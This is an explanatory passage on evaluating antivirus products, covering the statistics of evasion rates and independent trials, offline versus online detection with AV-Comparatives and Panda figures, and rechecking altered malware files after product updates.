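An attacker who can test in private gets many attempts, so even a 1% evasion rate matters. At that rate, the probability of at least one success in 300 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A detector that catches all 300 files in a test could still have a 1% evasion rate, in which case an attacker with 300 attempts would probably evade it.

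The trials also have to be independent. If a laboratory makes 30 versions each of ten malicious programs, and the product treats all versions of a program alike, the test has only ten independent trials. If there are no evasions in those ten, the true evasion rate could still be as high as 26%. This limit applies only to the kinds of change the testers tried, so a test of 300 padded files gives no evidence about packed ones.

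### Offline, online and after an update

The offline test should come first, because a connected product may upload an unknown file, and the vendor can then write a signature for the file or train on it.

The gap between a product's offline and online detection rates shows how much its protection depends on the vendor's servers. AV-Comparatives scans the files in its consumer malware test both offline and online before running them. A post in the forum thread *AV-Comparatives Consumer Malware Protection Test March 2026* quotes Panda's results as 56.1% detected offline, 88.2% detected online and 99.17% stopped once the testers had also run the remaining files. On those figures, a Panda customer without a connection would have had to rely on behavioural detection for nearly half of the malware. The business test runs its files only with cloud access, so its scores don't measure how well a product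 protects a factory or ship that is offline. For such customers, AV-Comparatives ran a separate certification in January 2026 on machines with no connection.

After an update, the tester should rerun the original set of altered files to check for regressions. Suppose the product now misses six files that it caught before and catches none that it missed. If the update had made no real difference, and each changed verdict were equally likely to go either way, all six would become misses only once in 64 times. Comparing verdicts file by file can therefore reveal a loss that would look like chance if the tester compared only the overall detection rates.

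The second batch should contain files altered in the same way but never shown to the product. If the vendor has only added signatures for the first batch, the product will do well on that batch but no better than before on the second.
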